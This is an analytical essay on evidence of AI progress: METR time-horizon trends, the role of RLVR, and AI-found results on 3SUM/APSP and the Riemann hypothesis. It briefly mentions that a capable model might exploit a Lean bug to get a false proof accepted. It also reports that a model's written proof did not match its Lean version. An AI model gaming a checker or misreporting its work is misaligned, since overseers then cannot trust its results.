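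The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could still be biased if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

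A long horizon on METR's tasks also doesn't mean a model can do equally long tasks in a real job. These tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so a newcomer could attempt them, whereas most real work depends on knowing the project and the people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

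Naam converted the estimates from a different capability index because METR's own tasks no longer measured the best models well. The ratios could be far off, but an error large enough to close a 33-fold gap seems unlikely. Closing that gap would take about five doublings, or nearly two years at the recent pace, if real work improves equally fast. Naam argues that real work improves more slowly, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

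### Whether the timing points to RLVR

METR's time horizon seems to have grown faster since around 2024. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The size of the speed-up depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the doubling time over the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but the figure for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by about 4.6 a year, and one of 131 days multiplies it by about 6.9.

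Part of the apparent acceleration may come from METR's use of the time tasks take people as its measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models covered most of the easier range in 2023 and 2024, when the trend seems to steepen.

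The easy stretch can't explain the later growth, which fell outside it. The horizon rose from about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, doubling roughly every three and a half months. Progress on other measures also sped up. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics, including an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and linked it to reasoning models.

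The date of the change is less certain. Epoch AI put it at April 2024 on its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and at October 2024 on METR's measure. After those dates, growth was 90% faster on the index and 40% faster on METR's measure. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, between the two dates, in September. An informal reanalysis of METR's data repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the models. It usually found a change in early 2024 and almost never one as late as September.

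If the earlier date is right, the first public reasoning models came too late to have started the acceleration. RLVR might still have started it, because companies could have trained models against automatic checks before they released models that write long chains of thought. Some people suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software work in mid-2024, was trained this way. But companies also used more and better programming data over the same period, and their models had better tools and more time to think.

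The timing makes the older kinds of human feedback a less likely explanation for a change of pace in 2024. OpenAI had used RLHF on InstructGPT by 2022 and trained Codex on GitHub code before that. Both methods may have supported the steady growth before 2024, and AI developers may have used far more of each later. They could explain a change of pace only if their use increased suddenly, and the trend lines don't show whether it did.

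The kinds of task that improved are a better clue to what caused the gains. Models are strongest where a program can check the answer, as one would expect if RLVR were the cause. People can rate the design of an evaluation as easily as a chatbot's reply, so if ratings were the main cause, work that needs judgment shouldn't lag so far behind. This is suggestive at most, because code and mathematics also have unusually plentiful training material, and models have also improved at designing evaluations, which no unit test can grade.

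Some evidence weighs against giving RLVR too much credit. Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. The expansion may have been gradual enough to speed up progress without a jump, or its effect may have been smaller than expected. METR's and Epoch AI's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the finished models they cover differ in many ways. To measure how much RLVR contributed, a company would have to train copies of one strong base model with and without it, then run both in the same scaffold on the same long tasks.

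## Solutions to open problems as evidence of new reasoning

A model that passes a test may have seen the answer in training, found it online or got a hint from a user. None of these can explain a correct solution to a problem nobody had solved before, because the solution was not on GitHub, no rater had approved it and no user could have supplied it in a correction. The model may still have learned every technique it used from people, but an open problem tests whether it can get further than they did, which is hard to test with known answers.

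Models solved many open problems in 2026. In March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote, in a note quoted by Willison (2026), that Claude Opus 4.6 had settled a question he had been working on for several weeks and that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. On October 6, OpenAI released more than 370 results. One of the best-documented cases, from the same autumn, is an algorithm for two textbook problems. Two leading experts rewrote it for other people to read and described how the model had found it.

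### Two problems that had resisted improvement

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. For the list −7, 1, 3, 4, the answer is yes, because −7 + 3 + 4 = 0. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, searches inward from both ends for two others that cancel it. Each of the n searches takes about n steps, so the total is about n² steps.

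The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points, where each connection has a length. The textbook method checks, for each of the n² pairs, whether a route through any of the n points is shorter, which takes about n³ steps.

Decades of work had reduced these totals only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Theorists therefore hypothesized that no algorithm can bring the exponent below 2 for 3SUM or below 3 for APSP, and they used these two hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard too. In February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues still called the limit on 3SUM a "long-standing barrier" in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*.

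Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Vassilevska Williams also co-wrote the February paper. For whole numbers of reasonable size, the new algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP.

The improvement makes no practical difference. Even ignoring the enormous constant factors, the new exponent would halve the work for 3SUM only on a list of about 10^376 numbers. The result matters because any exponent below 2 or 3 disproves the hypotheses. The same method also gives faster algorithms for many related problems, such as comparing tree-shaped data like the structures of RNA molecules. For other problems, it only removes the evidence that they are hard. For example, nobody now knows whether three points on a line can be found among n points in the plane in much less than n² time.

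### How the algorithm saves work

Earlier researchers had shown that a fast algorithm for a certain problem about triangles in networks would also give fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. They meant this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. The proof instead starts with a fast triangle algorithm and uses their result to get fast algorithms for the other two problems.

The triangle problem is equivalent to computing selected entries of a matrix product. Suppose the online shop has N customers and D products and wants to know how many products certain pairs of customers have both bought. It can record purchases in a table with N rows and D columns. Multiplying this table by a copy with its rows and columns swapped gives the answer for every pair of customers.

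Suppose D is 10,000 and the shop wants the answer for one pair in every 100. Comparing those pairs directly takes 10,000 steps per pair, or 100N² steps in total. Fast matrix multiplication fills in the whole table of answers in slightly more than N² steps, and it can't take fewer than N² because it writes down N² numbers. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is 0.56N² here, again ignoring constant factors. In this form, it requires N to be at least D^18, which means the shop would need at least 10^72 customers.

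The method builds on Volker Strassen's discovery, published in 1969, that two 2 × 2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this to blocks of a large matrix, then to blocks within those blocks, produces a tree of smaller jobs, with the actual multiplications at the ends of the branches, or leaves. In 1982, Don Coppersmith published an algorithm that builds such a tree from a different identity, due to Arnold Schönhage, which uses ten multiplications to compute two small matrix products at once.

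The new algorithm follows Coppersmith's but skips every branch that leads only to unrequested entries. This wouldn't work well with most known matrix algorithms, because each entry depends on many leaves, so even a sparse set of entries could depend on most of them.

It works with Schönhage's identity because each entry has only one leaf of its own and shares the rest with many other entries. Every step down the tree belongs to one of the identity's two small products. Relatively few leaves are reached mainly through one product, and many entries share each leaf reached mainly through the other. Balancing these effects shows that N²/√D wanted entries need only about N²/D^(1/18) leaves in total. The additions that prepare the leaves involve only one of the two matrices at a time, so the algorithm can do them once and reuse the results.

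The new method first lowers the exponent of an intermediate problem, Exact Triangle, from 3 to 2.9983, a saving of 0.0017. Known methods for extending this result to the original problems preserve half of that saving for 3SUM and a third for APSP, which is why their exponents look odd.

### What the model found and what the authors added

An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model, a version of Claude, to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on the difficulty of a problem related to Exact Triangle. The model instead developed the new algorithm, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. It produced 16 million tokens in the session without human input, or about 12 million words at three quarters of a word per token.

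Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. The two researchers say it is essentially the matrix algorithm they published, presented differently and with different numbers. The model had also found its own way of reducing Exact Triangle to the matrix problem, which they replaced with published reductions. They strengthened the result by turning the algorithm into a data structure that answers questions about single entries as the questions arrive, and used this to refute parts of three further conjectures.

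Even for their share of the work, they used Claude for writing, figures and checking details. After they finished, Anthropic used an internal model to write formal proofs in Lean of the paper's main theorems and every earlier result those theorems rely on. The refutation therefore doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the written proof, although the list of formalised theorems doesn't include the data structure.

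People had also come close to the idea. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with several identities, including a better-known one by Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, but did not succeed. The model's main contribution was to find an identity that works and prove that it does.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026. Its solution involved much more human guidance. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), explains the hypothesis in accessible terms. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number predicted this way by at most about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If n is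 a trillion, there are about 38 billion primes up to n, and √n is a million.

The Riemann hypothesis, in its usual form, is that the zeta function equals zero only on a certain line, apart from some trivial exceptions. Mathematicians had long known that the nontrivial zeros lie less than 1/2 away from the line. By October, AI had proved that they are at most 3/8 away, which Aaronson says had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. Anthropic had also described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a lesser result.

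Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released the full proof on November 20. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found it. Alpöge directed Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, then identified the right place to try them in the real problem.

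An older argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a relative of the hypothesis, depends on how many times a function vanishes at the same point, a property with no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating this with a chain of √X transformations, called theta lifts, for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected that suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins with a related OpenAI result from October 6 and ends on November 16, so another company's model may also have contributed to the work.

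Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and his account is the main evidence of who did what, but the correctness of the proof doesn't depend on it. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof: does the formal statement mean what people intend, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it exploit a bug in Lean? (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

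The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Aaronson points out that bugs in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. A capable model might find another such bug, so two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they can't accept a false result.

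None of this explains the proof to a person. Alpöge published no readable version and said at first that it would run to more than 250,000 pages, a figure Marcus repeated. Alpöge later called that number a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

### What these results rule out

The model can't have retrieved the 3SUM algorithm as a finished answer. Before October, papers on the subject generally assumed that no such algorithm existed, so only repeating the literature would have led to the conclusion that the task was hopeless.

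Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft on the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and at least one other mathematician had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft only on the day Alpöge released his proof, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in the draft. Mowshowitz describes the draft as a distinct approach. Claude therefore had no complete proof to copy.

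The solutions to open problems are strong evidence against the claim that models gained no new ability to reason, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they absorbed a great deal of human correction. Raters who had never heard of Exact Triangle could still have taught a model to write careful arguments, and experts could have written worked proofs for its training.

The results also don't show which stage of training mattered most. The model probably learned Coppersmith's algorithm and the known links between the problems in pretraining. RLVR may have taught it to check its steps and to keep working through 16 million tokens, and a scaffold may have managed a session of that length. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the session, but not how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic could test which stage mattered by giving the base model the same task, scaffold and number of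 tokens, and using Lean to identify a correct proof. This would extend the disputed pass@k comparisons to a problem far harder than an exam question.

Such a test would also need to count failures, because companies choose which results to publish and a successful session doesn't show how many others failed. If one session in 1,000 succeeded, each success would take about 16 billion tokens on average. Selective publication can't make a false theorem true, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that a model can find new results, but it leaves open how often a model can do so.

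Selection could also mean that models solve only the famous problems that happen to suit them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues that this explanation was reasonable before November. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one to watch. Only a week before the announcement, forecasters expected a solution around 2035. This is a good reply to the objection that the problem was chosen afterwards, though one solution is still weak evidence of how models would do on other problems.

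### Whether recombining known methods counts

The sceptics' best remaining argument is that the models recombined existing methods on a huge scale. The 3SUM case fits that description quite well. Schönhage's identity dates from 1981 and Coppersmith's algorithm from 1982, and most of the reductions are from the past two decades. The new steps were using the identity to skip unwanted work and counting the leaves that remained.

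Even so, this seems to have required reasoning. Human mathematicians also work mostly with methods they learned from others. Two people who knew the methods involved as well as anyone had tried something similar and failed. The model had to recognise a promising combination among very many and prove a bound that nobody had written down. If "retrieval" is broad enough to include all of that, it no longer describes a limit on what models can do.

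A stricter standard would require a new concept that other mathematicians adopt. The 3SUM algorithm might eventually meet it, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams hope that others will find similar uses for other identities. Hardly anyone can judge yet whether the Riemann proof does. Marcus wrote two days after the release that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts, but the Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof". According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That could mean that the proof recombines a very large number of existing methods, that it contains a new idea that ties them together, or both.

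Many of the October results have the same problem. OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, texted him that its proof felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". She complained that it cited earlier work without discussing why that work applied. A correct proof can still be poor mathematics if people can learn little from it.

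A correct Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying explanation is correct. Torres reports that the researchers Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared OpenAI's written proof of a result about fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two did not correspond. The model's explanation therefore doesn't always show how the checked argument works, let alone how the model discovered it.

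Marcus compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. He also argued that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He may be right about that proof, but the 3SUM session had no human input. According to Torres's summary of Quanta's account, most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt, which is further evidence that models don't always need months of expert guidance.

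The Deep Blue comparison is harder to assess. A chess program can't prove theorems, while the same general-purpose models both write software and do mathematics. But software and mathematics can both be checked automatically. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", and Marcus agrees that formal checking was essential. They disagree mainly about how many other important things can be tested this way. Yudkowsky thinks AI research is one of them.

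### Mistakes on easy tasks

A model that can solve a famous problem may still be unreliable on simple tasks. If it had an independent 3% chance of making a mistake on each invoice it checked, it would get through 20 invoices without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

Such slips aren't good evidence that the models don't reason, because people also make careless mistakes on easy tasks, and those mistakes don't invalidate a correct proof. Solving an open problem takes only one success, and a checker can reject any number of failures. The model that found the 3SUM algorithm could have followed hundreds of false leads in its 16 million tokens without affecting the result. But someone who asks an assistant to read a chart or check an invoice usually sees one answer and has no equivalent of Lean to check it.
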